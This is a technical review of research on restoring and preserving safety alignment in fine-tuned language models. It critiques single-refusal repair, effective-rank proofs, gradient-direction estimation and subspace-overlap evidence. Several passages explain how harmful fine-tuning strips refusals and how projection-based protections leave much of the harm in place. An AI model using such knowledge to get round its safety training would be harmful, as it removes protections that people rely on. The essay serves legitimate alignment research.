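Zhang and colleagues found that using more than one refusal added little safety and noticeably reduced task performance, so they recommend using one. But unless they adjusted the number of epochs, more examples also meant more training. Training on fifty refusals, one at a time for ten epochs, takes 500 steps, while training on one refusal takes ten. The extra steps could account for the whole drop in task performance. A fair comparison would keep the number of steps fixed and vary only the number of different refusals.

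The team also repaired Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each damaged with 100 harmful examples, and three 7-billion-parameter models damaged with 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful examples respectively. All of them converged within ten epochs.

A theorem accompanies these results. It uses the effective rank of a matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest. Eigenvalues of 10, 4 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.5. The theorem has two main assumptions:

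- **Low effective rank:** near the current weights, some matrix H with largest eigenvalue at most ℓ and effective rank at most r bounds the curvature of the loss.
- **The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality:** ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L\*), where L is the loss and L\* is its lowest possible value. The gradient therefore can't vanish until the loss is as low as it can go.

If the step size η is at most 1/(ℓr), each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining excess loss, L − L\*, by at most 1 − μη. Bringing the excess below ε then takes on the order of

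r · (ℓ/μ) · log((L₀ − L\*)/ε)

steps, where L₀ is the starting loss. The number of weights doesn't appear, and Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why large models recover as fast as small ones.

The theorem can't be evidence that safety has low rank, because it assumes low rank. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption with the singular values of their gradients, which don't measure curvature. Effective rank also depends heavily on small eigenvalues. A matrix with 20 eigenvalues of 1 and 6.5 billion eigenvalues of 0.000001 has an effective rank of about 6,520, even though only 20 of its eigenvalues are large.

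In fact, the proof doesn't need low rank. It starts from a bound on the loss after one step,

L − η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg,

where g is the gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace gᵀHg with the larger quantity ℓr‖g‖². But since H has no eigenvalue above ℓ, gᵀHg is never more than ℓ‖g‖². With this tighter bound, the same proof allows steps of size 1/ℓ and removes r from the number of steps altogether. This is the standard result for gradient descent under these conditions, and it was already independent of the number of weights. The detour through effective rank makes the bound r times worse.

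The theorem is also too weak to explain recovery in ten steps. Since μ can't exceed ℓ, if r were 20, the theorem would guarantee a reduction of at most one twentieth of the excess loss per step, so about 60% could remain after ten steps. The theorem also covers only the loss on the single training example, so it would apply equally well to a model learning to recite a library's opening hours in a few steps.

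### Estimating a direction or relearning to refuse?

One refusal could restore safety in a damaged model because the model still has most of what it needs to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses whenever h + b is above zero, where h is how harmful a request seems and b is a general readiness to refuse. Harmful requests have h between 5 and 9, and harmless ones have h of at most 1. With b = −3, the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one. Harmful fine-tuning then lowers b to −10, and the model stops refusing altogether.

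Training on any refusal raises b, and raising it by 7 restores the original behaviour in every category. The example doesn't need to contain information about which requests are harmful, because the model still computes h. A two-sentence reply could hardly contain enough information to sort 330 requests.

Other work makes this explanation plausible. Several studies suggest that alignment acts mainly on the first tokens of a reply. If so, a repair may only have to change how the reply begins. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) lists this shallow alignment among the reasons that fine-tuning undoes safety so easily. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, 2026) describes a repair method based on loss geometry that the original and fine-tuned models share, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves much of the original structure in place.

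In the toy model, b is a shared direction and every refusal's gradient has a component along it, so relearning is compatible with a dominant safety direction. But a successful repair is very weak evidence of how accurately one example estimates that direction. An update with a cosine of only 0.5 with b raises b as much as an update exactly along b, if its step is twice as long.

Protecting a direction during fine-tuning requires a much more accurate estimate than repairing a model does, so an estimate good enough for repair could be nearly useless for protection. Suppose a harmful update lies exactly along the true safety direction, and a developer removes its component along an estimate whose cosine with that direction is c. The fraction of the harm that remains is 1 − c², which is 19% when c = 0.9 and 75% when c = 0.5.

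The ten steps may not have followed the gradient. Zhang and colleagues don't name their optimiser, but their learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is typical for Adam. Across the 6.5 billion weights in Llama 2's main matrices, Adam's first step would have a length of about 1.6. A plain gradient step at that rate would have a length of 0.0002 if the gradient's norm were 10. Adam moves weights with tiny gradient entries as far as those with large ones, so the update could look quite different from the gradient's leading components.

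Three experiments would test the estimation claim more directly, and *Safety at One Shot* reports none of them:

- Repair the same damaged model with several different refusals and compute the cosines between the total weight updates. They should be high if each refusal finds the same direction.
- Train the damaged model to refuse one harmless request, such as the earlier one about baking bread, and see whether that restores safety too.
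- Train a base model that never had alignment training on the single refusal. If it went on answering harmful requests, recovery would depend on what earlier alignment had left in the damaged model's weights.

### Refusals of harmless requests

In the toy model, raising b by 10 instead of 7 would make the model refuse some harmless requests too. The ASR would be zero either way, so it can't show whether a repair has made the model refuse too much. This is worth checking in all three open models, because their ASRs fell below the original values.

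Zhang and colleagues didn't run a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They mention excessive refusal only for the direct edit, at strengths above 1.2. Their other tests rule out blanket refusal, because a model that declined arithmetic or general-knowledge questions would have scored lower, but few of those questions sound dangerous. *Refuse without Refusal*, a study of how safety training causes false refusals, gives "Where can I shoot a good photo?" as an example of a question that a model might wrongly refuse.

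The form of the chosen refusal is also a concern. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that fine-tuning on repetitive refusal templates often makes models decline harmless requests. Training on a single reply for ten steps is as repetitive as training can be, but it is also very little training. *Refuse without Refusal* finds that training on the reasons for refusing, without the statement of refusal, reduces false refusals and preserves safety. The refusal that Zhang and colleagues selected contains an apology, a statement of refusal and a pointer to guidelines, but no reason.

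Still, a model can become safer than the original without refusing many more harmless requests. Han and Takahashi built a safety patch from a direction in an aligned model's activations and added it to public fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model. Fine-tuning had lowered these models' safety by 4.9 points on average, and the patch raised it by 8.5, with little change in excessive refusal. In their Qwen models, excessive refusal increased more as safety improved. They measured excessive refusal with three public benchmarks, which anyone could also run on a model repaired with a single refusal.

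## How many examples should the estimate need, and how can it mislead?

A rough estimate of the safety direction is enough to repair a model, but protecting that direction during fine-tuning requires an accurate one. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues say a single sample gives an efficient estimate, but they don't say in the abstract how accurate it is. The accuracy depends mainly on how similar the gradients of different refusals are.

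### A shared part plus noise

If every refusal's gradient is scaled to length 1, each one can be written as g = m + e, where m is the part that all refusals share and e is noise that differs from one refusal to the next. If the noise is independent and averages to zero, the average inner product of two gradients is the squared length of m. Because the gradients have length 1, this is also their average cosine, r, and the noise has a squared length of about 1 − r.

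Averaging n gradients leaves m unchanged and divides the squared length of the noise by n. The average therefore has a squared length of r + (1 − r)/n, of which r lies along m. Its cosine with the shared direction is about

√(r / (r + (1 − r)/n)) = √(nr / (1 + (n − 1)r))

The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict the reliability of a test with n questions from the correlation between questions.

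| Cosine between two examples (r) | 1 example | 10 examples | 100 examples | Examples needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 10 |
| 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 84 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 917 |

As in the earlier projection example, gradient projection leaves a share of the harm equal to 1 minus the squared cosine. With r = 0.5, this share is 50% for one example and 9% for ten. With r = 0.1, it is 90% for one example, 47% for ten and 8% for a hundred.

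The derivation assumes that the noise is independent across examples, has the same size in each, and spreads over so many directions that two noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. It also assumes that the examples represent the requests the developer cares about. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because refusals about malware presumably share something that refusals about fraud lack.

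Suppose 30% of each gradient's squared length is common to all refusals, 20% is common only to refusals in the same category, and 50% is unique. Two malware refusals then have a cosine of 0.5, so the formula predicts that the average of ten will have a cosine of 0.95 with the direction common to all refusals. The actual cosine is only 0.74, because averaging doesn't remove the part common only to malware refusals. Averaging a thousand malware refusals would raise it to just 0.77, while averaging ten refusals from ten different categories would raise it to 0.90.

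### How similar are the gradients of different refusals?

None of the main studies of safety gradients reports r directly. The spectra from Guo and colleagues imply a cosine of about 0.37 between refusal gradients, if all the gradients had equal length.

An older study, *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), gives a second hint. Its detector of harmful requests for Llama 2 paired each request with the reply "Sure" and compared the resulting gradient with the average gradient of two harmful reference requests. These gradients are for complying rather than refusing, but the reply "I'm Sorry" worked almost as well.

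In one variant, they flattened the whole gradient and flagged any request whose cosine with the reference was above 0.4. This caught 68% of the harmful requests in a public test set. In the model of a shared part plus noise, if two examples have an expected cosine of r, a new example has an expected cosine of r/√((1 + r)/2) with the average of two others. A value of 0.4 corresponds to r = 0.33, which is close to the figure from Guo and colleagues.

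If r is between 0.33 and 0.37, an estimate from one example has a cosine of about 0.6 with the shared direction. Removing that estimate from a harmful update would leave about two thirds of the harm, while removing an average over ten examples would leave about 15%. These figures are rough inferences from data that the teams collected for other purposes.

Anyone who has the gradients can measure r without comparing every pair. Assuming equal lengths again, the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared length of single gradients is r + (1 − r)/n. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues computed both single gradients and the average over 256 refusals, so they could have calculated r from the lengths alone.

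Xie and colleagues also varied the number of harmful reference requests, drawing them at random from a pool of ten. They scored the detector by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector:

| Harmful reference requests | Average score | Standard deviation over 10 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.911 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.022 |
| 10 (the whole pool) | 0.932 | – |

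More examples improved the result only slightly, but made it depend much less on which examples the team chose. A detector only has to rank harmful requests above harmless ones, so a rough direction is enough.

Their main detector used only the rows and columns of the gradient matrices in which harmful requests agreed with the reference and harmless ones didn't. Using these instead of the whole gradient raised the score on the same test set from 0.633 to 0.755. However, they selected from about 2.5 million rows and columns using only four requests, two harmful and two harmless, so many could have fit this pattern by chance.

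In the extreme case, each gradient is a rank-one matrix and all four have nearly the same input pattern, so every row's cosine is close to +1 or −1. If the signs were random, the gradients for the two harmful requests would point the same way in half of the rows, and those for both harmless requests would point the opposite way in a quarter of that half. The test would therefore pass 12.5% of rows by chance, and it actually passed 11.8%. This makes the selection weak evidence of "safety-critical" weights. The detector's performance on new requests is better evidence that its reference captures something general.

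### The gradient noise scale

Researchers who train large networks face the same estimation problem when they choose a batch size. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) define the "simple noise scale" as the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true average gradient. If a batch has n examples, the noise scale divided by n gives the expected squared error of the estimated gradient, relative to the squared length of the true average gradient.

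In the model above, the noise scale is B = (1 − r)/r, and the cosine formula simplifies to √(n/(n + B)). A batch of n = B examples therefore gives a cosine of 0.71. A single example reaches that cosine only if B is at most 1, but B is 1.7 when r = 0.37 and 9 when r = 0.1.

Noise scales in ordinary training are often far larger. McCandlish and colleagues measured values from 2,000 to 100,000 during the main phase of training a network to classify ImageNet photographs. Even at 2,000, a single photograph's gradient would have a cosine of only 0.02 with the average gradient. If the estimates for refusals are right, refusal gradients are very uniform by comparison, but a fair test would compare them with gradients from harmless text that is equally short and repetitive.

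McCandlish and colleagues expected the noise scale to grow as a model improves, because the average gradient shrinks while the noise stays roughly constant, and they found that it usually does. An aligned model's average safety gradient is already small, whereas a damaged model makes the same large error on almost every refusal. A single refusal might therefore give a better estimate in a damaged model than in an aligned one, though this needs measuring because the noise could shrink along with the average gradient. The difference would matter because Zhang and colleagues tested repair in damaged models, whereas a developer trying to protect an aligned model needs the estimate from that model.

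They also warn that different parts of the gradient can have very different noise scales. A single r for the whole model could hide the fact that one example is enough for some weight matrices while a hundred are too few for others.

### What one example can't show

A single example gives a rough estimate of the average direction, but no information about how examples differ. Suppose one refusal has the gradient (3, 1). Every refusal might have this gradient, or the next one might have (3, −1), in which case the shared part is (3, 0) and the 1 was noise. We need a second example to tell these cases apart. In general, n examples show at most n − 1 directions of variation around their average.

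The 20 large components in one refusal's gradient don't get around this limit, because they aren't directions in which examples differ.

Variation among the gradients matters because the shared direction captures only part of each one. If r = 0.37, 63% of a typical gradient's squared length lies outside the shared direction, even if that direction is estimated perfectly. A fine-tuning step that avoids the shared direction can still damage particular refusals, so a developer who wants to protect them needs to know the other directions too.

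Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, needs many more examples than averaging does if the variation is spread across many directions. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) studies the limit in which the number of examples stays fixed while the dimension grows. This limit suits gradients well, since a study might have 100 of them with 16.8 million entries each. The estimated leading direction converges to the true one if the variance along the true direction grows faster than the dimension. If that variance grows more slowly, the estimate becomes perpendicular to the true direction, which statisticians call strong inconsistency.

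When one direction is strong and the rest of the variance is spread evenly, the earlier formula gives a good approximation if r is replaced by that direction's share of the total variance. A direction with 5% of the variance has an estimated cosine of 0.59 from ten examples and 0.92 from a hundred. At 1%, the figures are 0.30 and 0.71.

Assuming that only a few weights matter can reduce the number of examples needed, because the method can then ignore the noise in the others. But *Consistency of Sparse PCA in High Dimension, Low Sample Size Contexts* (2011) shows that if the signal is too weak, even an oracle method, which is given the entries that matter in advance, ends up with an estimate perpendicular to the true direction.

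### When a gap makes a subspace reliable

Real gradient noise isn't spread evenly, so a strong noise direction can take the place of a real one. The Davis–Kahan theorem gives a condition that rules this out. In the version that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove, the angle θ between a true eigenvector and its estimate satisfies

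sin θ ≤ 2 × (error in the matrix) / (gap)

The error is the largest factor by which the difference between the estimated and true matrices can stretch a vector. The gap is the distance from the eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour among the true eigenvalues.

For example, suppose the true matrix has eigenvalues of 3 along one axis and 1 along another, a gap of 2. An error slightly larger than 1 can change these values to 1.99 and 2. The second axis then has the larger eigenvalue, so the estimated leading direction is perpendicular to the true one. An error of 0.1 turns the leading direction by at most about 6 degrees.

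*Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses a form of the bound that covers the k leading eigenvectors together and depends on the gap between eigenvalues k and k + 1. This is why a dominant direction can be much easier to estimate than a safety subspace. In the refusal spectra from Guo and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue had a share of 0.491 and the next four had a combined share of 0.166, so the gap after the first eigenvalue is at least 0.325 and the gap after the fifth is at most 0.042.

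If these averaged shares came from one matrix and the estimate had an error of 0.05, the first estimated direction would have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the true direction. For the five-dimensional subspace, the bound on the sine of the angle between the estimated and true subspaces would be at least 2.4, which guarantees nothing because a sine can't exceed 1.

Wedin's theorem is the equivalent for singular vectors, which researchers get when they take the SVD of a gradient matrix directly. In the version from Yu and colleagues, the bound for the leading singular vector is 2(2σ₁ + ε)ε/(σ₁² − σ₂²), where ε is the largest singular value of the error. With singular values of 9, 3 and 1 and an error of 1, the bound is 0.53. For the two leading vectors together, the denominator falls from 72 to 8 and the bound rises above 4.

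An estimate from a single refusal has a much larger error than that. If r = 0.37, its noise is 1.3 times as long as the shared part. The theorem then gives a guarantee only if the noise is spread over many singular directions, and the gradient of a short text doesn't have many. These are worst-case bounds, so an estimate from one example may still be good, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### How the overlap score can mislead

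Zhang and colleagues report overlap scores of 0.75 to 0.94 for single refusals, but these scores are hard to interpret. For two subspaces of equal dimension, the score is the average squared cosine of the angles between them. A score of 0.85 for 20 directions could mean that all 20 are about 23 degrees off, or that 17 match exactly and three are missing entirely. The missing three could include the strongest.

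The score also rises with the number of directions kept, because larger subspaces overlap more by chance, and it reaches 1 if either subspace fills the whole space. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many directions they kept, and the meaning of their scores depends heavily on that number.

The token bound allows the average gradient over 256 refusals to have full rank. If it did, and all its singular vectors were kept, its output patterns would span the entire output space in five of Llama 2's seven matrix types, so the overlap with any gradient would be 1. The up and gate matrices have 11,008 outputs but at most 4,096 singular vectors, so chance overlap there would be 0.37. The average over the seven types would be 0.82, even for unrelated gradients.

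The three refusals scored 0.85, 0.84 and 0.75 in Llama 2. The lowest score would be hard to get without discarding some directions, so the team probably discarded some. For the other three models, the same calculation gives chance levels of 0.77 to 0.80, and the reported scores are 0.83 to 0.94. The scores are impressive if the team kept only 20 directions per matrix, but they mean very little if it kept thousands.

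Ponkshe and colleagues handle this better in their study of weight updates. They keep enough directions to reach a chosen share of the energy, repeat the comparison for many shares, and plot the chance level alongside each result. They point out that the comparison approaches a full-rank one when the share is large.

An example also resembles any average that includes it. Two perpendicular gradients of equal length each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average. When Xie and colleagues selected rows and columns, they compared their two harmful reference requests with an average that included them. With ten examples and r = 0.1, each of the ten has an expected cosine of 0.44 with their average, compared with 0.23 for a new example.

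Zhang and colleagues chose their best refusal from the same 256 examples that they averaged. With that many examples, including the chosen refusal in the average has a tiny effect on the cosine. The effect on subspace overlap can be larger, because an example with an unusually long gradient can put its own patterns among the leading directions of the average. Leaving the chosen refusal out of the average would remove the problem with almost no downside.

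### A procedure for estimating and testing the direction

1. **Choose varied examples.** Ten categories are worth more than a thousand examples from one. Zhang and colleagues cover 11 categories of request, but with very similar refusals. Varying the replies as well would stop a common opening from passing for a safety direction.

2. **Scale the gradients to equal length.** Bach and colleagues select training examples by the median gradient length because a few gradients are far longer than the rest. If nine gradients have length 1 and one has length 10, their plain average is only as accurate as an average of about three equal ones. Neither the average in *Safety at One Shot* nor the Fisher matrix from Guo and colleagues includes this rescaling.

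3. **Average, decompose, or do both.** The average keeps its sign, so it shows which way to move in order to strengthen refusals. Decomposing a stack of gradients, as Chen and colleagues do, also reveals how examples differ, but it loses the sign.

4. **Choose the number of directions by repeatability.** Split the examples into two groups with different categories and wordings, estimate the directions in each, and keep only those that appear in both. For the average direction, the cosine between the two groups' estimates is about the square of each one's cosine with the shared direction, so agreement of 0.81 implies an accuracy of about 0.9. Zhang and colleagues instead chose 20 or 50 components by checking whether refusals came back, which is a test of repair.

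5. **Test on refusals that played no part in the estimate.** These should include new harm categories, new wordings and other languages. Even a perfect estimate of the shared direction has an expected cosine of only √r with a new refusal, or 0.61 if r = 0.37, so that is the ceiling to compare results with. Xie and colleagues tested their reference on two public collections of new requests. The category experiments in *Safety at One Shot* come close to a test on new categories, but they measure how often the repaired model refuses, not where the gradients point. Neither team breaks down its results by language.

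6. **Run the same test on control subspaces.** Ponkshe and colleagues use two random controls, one built from a random matrix and one from randomly chosen singular vectors of the real alignment update. They also compare updates from mathematics training. All of these come from weight updates, so a study of gradients would have to build its own. Random directions capture so little of a large gradient that they are very easy to beat. A subspace estimated in the same way from harmless replies of the same length is a much harder control. If it captures as much of the new refusals' gradients as the safety subspace does, the procedure has found directions common to short replies in general.

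## Are these directions specific to safety?

The few directions that hold most of a refusal gradient could matter just as much for ordinary tasks such as arithmetic. A subspace is concentrated if it holds most of the safety gradient, and specific to safety if ordinary tasks barely use it. A developer needs both properties, because blocking updates in a subspace that ordinary tasks also use would block ordinary learning too.

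The spectrum of safety gradients alone can't show whether a subspace is specific to safety. Suppose 20 output patterns account for 90% of the squared length of the safety gradient in a matrix with 4,096 outputs. Removing them would reduce first-order progress on arithmetic by 0.5% if they account for 0.5% of the arithmetic gradient's squared length, which is the chance level, but by 60% if they account for 60%. The CER of the safety gradient is the same in both cases.

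The main experiments on specificity use weight updates and activations instead of gradients, and they seem to disagree.

### An early attempt to separate safety from utility

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of Llama 2's chat models that are used only for refusals. They passed harmful requests and refusals through the model and recorded each weight matrix W's outputs for the reply tokens. The SVD of these outputs gives the directions in which they are strongest. If the columns of U are the top few directions, UUᵀW is the part of W that produces outputs along them.

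The top pattern, which was the most important for refusals, was also essential for other tasks. Removing it alone lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 0.58 to 0.38. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two options and three offer four.

They then found the strongest output patterns for ordinary instructions and removed only the part of the safety patterns perpendicular to those. In one setting, this raised the attack success rate from zero to 71% and left accuracy at 0.58. The removed part took up fewer than 100 of a matrix's 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%.

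So a small part of the weights matters much more for refusals than for those six tests. But this part is what remains after subtracting everything that refusals share with ordinary replies, which presumably includes most of the top safety pattern. The measurements may also overstate how specific this part is to safety, because the tests don't require the model to write anything and the attack success rate counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, even an incoherent one.

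### Keeping only the alignment directions

Ponkshe and colleagues tested subspaces built from weight updates in five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they took the SVD of the alignment update (the aligned weights minus the base weights) and kept the top k left singular vectors as the columns of U. They also fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. They then projected each fine-tuning update Δ onto the alignment directions, giving UUᵀΔ, and added the result to the aligned weights.

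If the alignment directions were specific to safety, this filter should let through most of the harm from the harmful update and little of the skill from the maths update. One random control used k singular vectors picked at random from the alignment update, and the other used the k leading singular vectors of a random matrix. A school maths test measured utility, and GPT-4o-mini scored replies to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

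In Llama 2, the full updates raised maths accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.41. With only the top quarter of the alignment directions, the scores were 0.24 and 2.34. With a random quarter of the update's singular vectors, they were 0.23 and 1.91. Expressed as shares of the full effect, the results for all five models are:

| Model | Maths gain, top quarter | Maths gain, random quarter | Added harm, top quarter | Added harm, random quarter |
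|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

The top directions didn't hold more of either update than random ones. The share of squared length that the filter kept grew in proportion to k for all three kinds of subspace. But movement along the top directions changed behaviour more, usually for maths as well as for harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions the model is sensitive to in general.

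The results for maths and harm are only roughly similar. Averaged over the five models, the top quarter of directions let through 38% of the added harm, against 17% for a random quarter. For maths, the figures were 29% and 19%. The maths figures are also imprecise. With 1,319 test problems, an accuracy of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.012, and the top and random quarters differ in accuracy by only 0.01 in the three larger models. The evidence that the top directions also help ordinary learning is clearest in the two smallest models.

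The smallest subspace tested had 1% of the directions, or about 40 per matrix in Llama 2, and let through only 4% of the added harm. Harmful fine-tuning therefore doesn't act mainly through the top few alignment directions.

The team repeated the tests with the update produced by training the base model only on safe replies. This update is a poor proxy for safety, because Llama 2 trained this way still scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's aligned version.

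Other checks support the main result. It also held in a Llama 3.2 1B model whose safety training used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. No single layer of the smallest Qwen model separated safety from learning. In the two smaller Qwen models, the filters did not change general knowledge or how often the models refused harmless requests.

### Removing the directions from a mixed update

Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. This time they removed the alignment directions from the update and kept the rest, Δ − UUᵀΔ. If the harmfulness came from those directions, removing them should have lowered it much faster than it lowered maths accuracy.

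Removing the alignment directions lowered maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, and it lowered harmfulness by a similar amount. Shrinking the whole update would also lower both, so a filter is useful only if it loses less accuracy for the same drop in harmfulness.

One weakness of the test is that its filter, if it followed the printed formula, couldn't remove everything from the up and gate matrices, which have more outputs than singular vectors. In the largest Qwen model, these matrices have 18,944 outputs and at most 3,584 singular vectors, so removing 99% of the vectors would still leave about four fifths of a randomly spread update. This mismatch could explain why keeping 99% of the directions gave that model a maths accuracy of 0.77 instead of the full 0.81.

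The results for removing the directions appear only as curves. According to their captions, the tables for the mixed data show the results of keeping the directions, and the scores rise with the share of directions, which is consistent with the captions. For Llama 2, the five harmfulness scores for the top directions match those for the random matrix to two decimals. Separately edited models are unlikely to agree so exactly, so one row may be a copying error.

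### Which updates overlap most?

The filters test only subspaces chosen in advance. To look for a safety subspace elsewhere, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the leading output patterns of the alignment, maths and harmful fine-tuning updates. They reasoned that if a safety subspace exists, alignment and harmful fine-tuning should share it, because alignment teaches the model to refuse and harmful fine-tuning undoes this.

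All three pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates did not have the highest overlap in any layer of any model. The maths and harmful updates overlapped most in the main comparison, and the maths and safety updates overlapped most when the team started from the models trained only on safe replies.

The ranking is weaker evidence against a safety subspace than it seems, because the maths and harmful updates start from the same weights and use the same training settings. Suppose each update has 20 leading directions. The maths and harmful updates might share 15 for this reason, while the alignment and harmful updates share three others that control refusal. The maths and harmful updates would then overlap most even though a small safety subspace exists. A better test is whether the alignment and harmful updates share directions that are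 absent from several ordinary updates.

Ponkshe and colleagues reverse the sign of the alignment update before comparing it with the other updates, but this doesn't affect the overlap score, which ignores sign. A signed cosine would show whether harmful training undoes the alignment update or moves the weights in a different direction within the same subspace.

### Harmful and harmless activations

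In the last experiment, the team ran 5,000 competition maths problems and 5,000 harmful prompts from each of two collections through the aligned and fine-tuned models. At each layer, they collected the activations for the last generated token and compared the leading directions of the three sets. The directions for the maths problems overlapped with those for the harmful prompts more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than the directions for the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. Replacing the maths problems with harmless prompts from a refusal dataset gave similar results in the smallest Qwen model.

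Harmful and harmless prompts can produce distinguishable activations even when the leading directions of the two sets overlap heavily. Suppose every harmless prompt has the activation (10, 1) and every harmful one has (10, −1). The leading directions of the two sets have an overlap of 0.96, because both mostly reflect the shared 10, but the sign of the second number separates the sets perfectly. Wei and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of single attention heads in Llama 2, and more than half of the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy.

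Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a given model, but they dispute that these directions form a stable subspace that encodes only safety. Their conclusion that safety alignment "is not linearly separable" is therefore stronger than their overlap scores support.

### Adding a safety component without side effects

Two papers from ACL 2025 report more separation between safety directions and others. *LSSF* builds its subspace much as Wei and colleagues did, from a model's outputs on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals. It gets a safety vector by fine-tuning the aligned model on 500 harmful answers and reversing the weight change. It then projects this vector onto the subspace and adds the result to a model that no longer refuses.

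After the repair, a Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned to sort questions by topic refused 100% of AdvBench's harmful requests, up from 4%, and its sorting accuracy stayed at about 0.64. With a rival method that adds the whole safety vector, the model refused only 33% of the requests and its accuracy fell to 0.25.

To test isolation, the team trained Llama 3.1 to resist jailbreaks and compared the full weight change with its projection onto the safety subspace:

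| | Jailbreak prompts refused | AdvBench requests refused | Hard reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81% | 87% | 68.3 | 81.7 |
| With the full change | 92% | 98% | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| With the projected change | 92% | 98% | 68.5 | 81.9 |

The projection kept the whole safety gain and removed the damage to other abilities. The team infers that the safety subspace is independent of general ability.

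The result shows that one particular change inside the subspace did no measurable harm. Ordinary tasks may still use the subspace, since nobody tested this by removing it or by training on another task within it. Nobody compared it with a random subspace of the same rank either. The closest comparison was DARE, which deletes random entries of the weight change but enlarges the others to compensate, so it doesn't make the change any smaller on average.

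The accompanying proof that the safety vector and the model share a subspace doesn't settle whether these directions are specific to safety either. It assumes that the part of the safety vector that suppresses general ability has no effect on safety, and therefore doesn't appear among the leading output patterns. This assumption is close to the conclusion the proof is meant to support. The subspace also isn't always small. At one setting, two matrices in the same layer differ by more than 30 percentage points in the share of directions they keep, so at least one keeps over 30%.

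### Scoring singular vectors for safety

*Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization* (Gu, Wang and Mao, 2025) starts from the singular vectors of the weights themselves. Each output pattern u is scored by the share of its squared length that lies in the subspace of refusal outputs, minus the share that lies in the subspace of ordinary outputs. A pattern with shares of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.1, while one with shares of 0.3 and 0.05 scores 0.25, so the second ranks higher even though it matters less for refusals.

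They use the 128 top-scoring patterns in each matrix as the starting point for LoRA safety training. If the patterns are specific to safety, this training should do less damage to other abilities. They compared it with an ordinary LoRA and with other choices of singular vectors in Llama 3, using two existing methods of safety training:

| Starting point | ReFAT: attack success | ReFAT: utility | CAT: attack success | CAT: utility |
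|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 12.3% | 80.5 | 19.1% | 56.6 |
| Random singular vectors | 10.6% | 80.9 | 15.8% | 76.4 |
| Highest safety share | 10.6% | 81.3 | 15.6% | 75.6 |
| Safety minus utility | 9.7% | 82.2 | 10.2% | 76.8 |

The scored vectors did best in every column. But with CAT, random singular vectors gave 98% of the improvement in utility, so almost all of it came from starting with singular vectors of any kind. With ReFAT, the scored vectors' advantage over random ones is larger but still small, at 1.3 points. With CAT, the scored vectors seem to help safety more than utility. Training can also change the vectors after initialization, so the update isn't confined to the chosen subspace.

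Gu and colleagues repeated the selection after adding a second set of harmful requests. On average, only 60% of the top vectors stayed the same, though training with the new selection worked about as well. Their score therefore identifies useful vectors, but not a fixed set of safety vectors.

### Do other data lead to the same region?

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this kind of stability with ten sets of harmful requests. Their score is the number of weights or neurons they selected with all ten sets, divided by the number they selected with at least one. One method, SNIP, multiplies each weight by its gradient and takes the absolute value, so it is closer to a safety gradient than the other methods here. For the top 1% of weights in Llama 2, the score was 0.29, and it fell to 0.18 after they excluded the 2% of weights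 most important for ordinary instructions. For a method that selects whole neurons in Llama 3, the score fell from 0.58 to 0.19.

These scores are far from 1, but the selected regions aren't arbitrary, because ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common. The fall in the scores is more informative, because it would happen if the part of a safety region that is selected most consistently was also the part least specific to safety. For example, if two selections of 100 neurons share 60, their score is 60/140 = 0.43. If 50 of those 60 also serve ordinary tasks, excluding them leaves 10 shared out of 90, and the score falls to 0.11.

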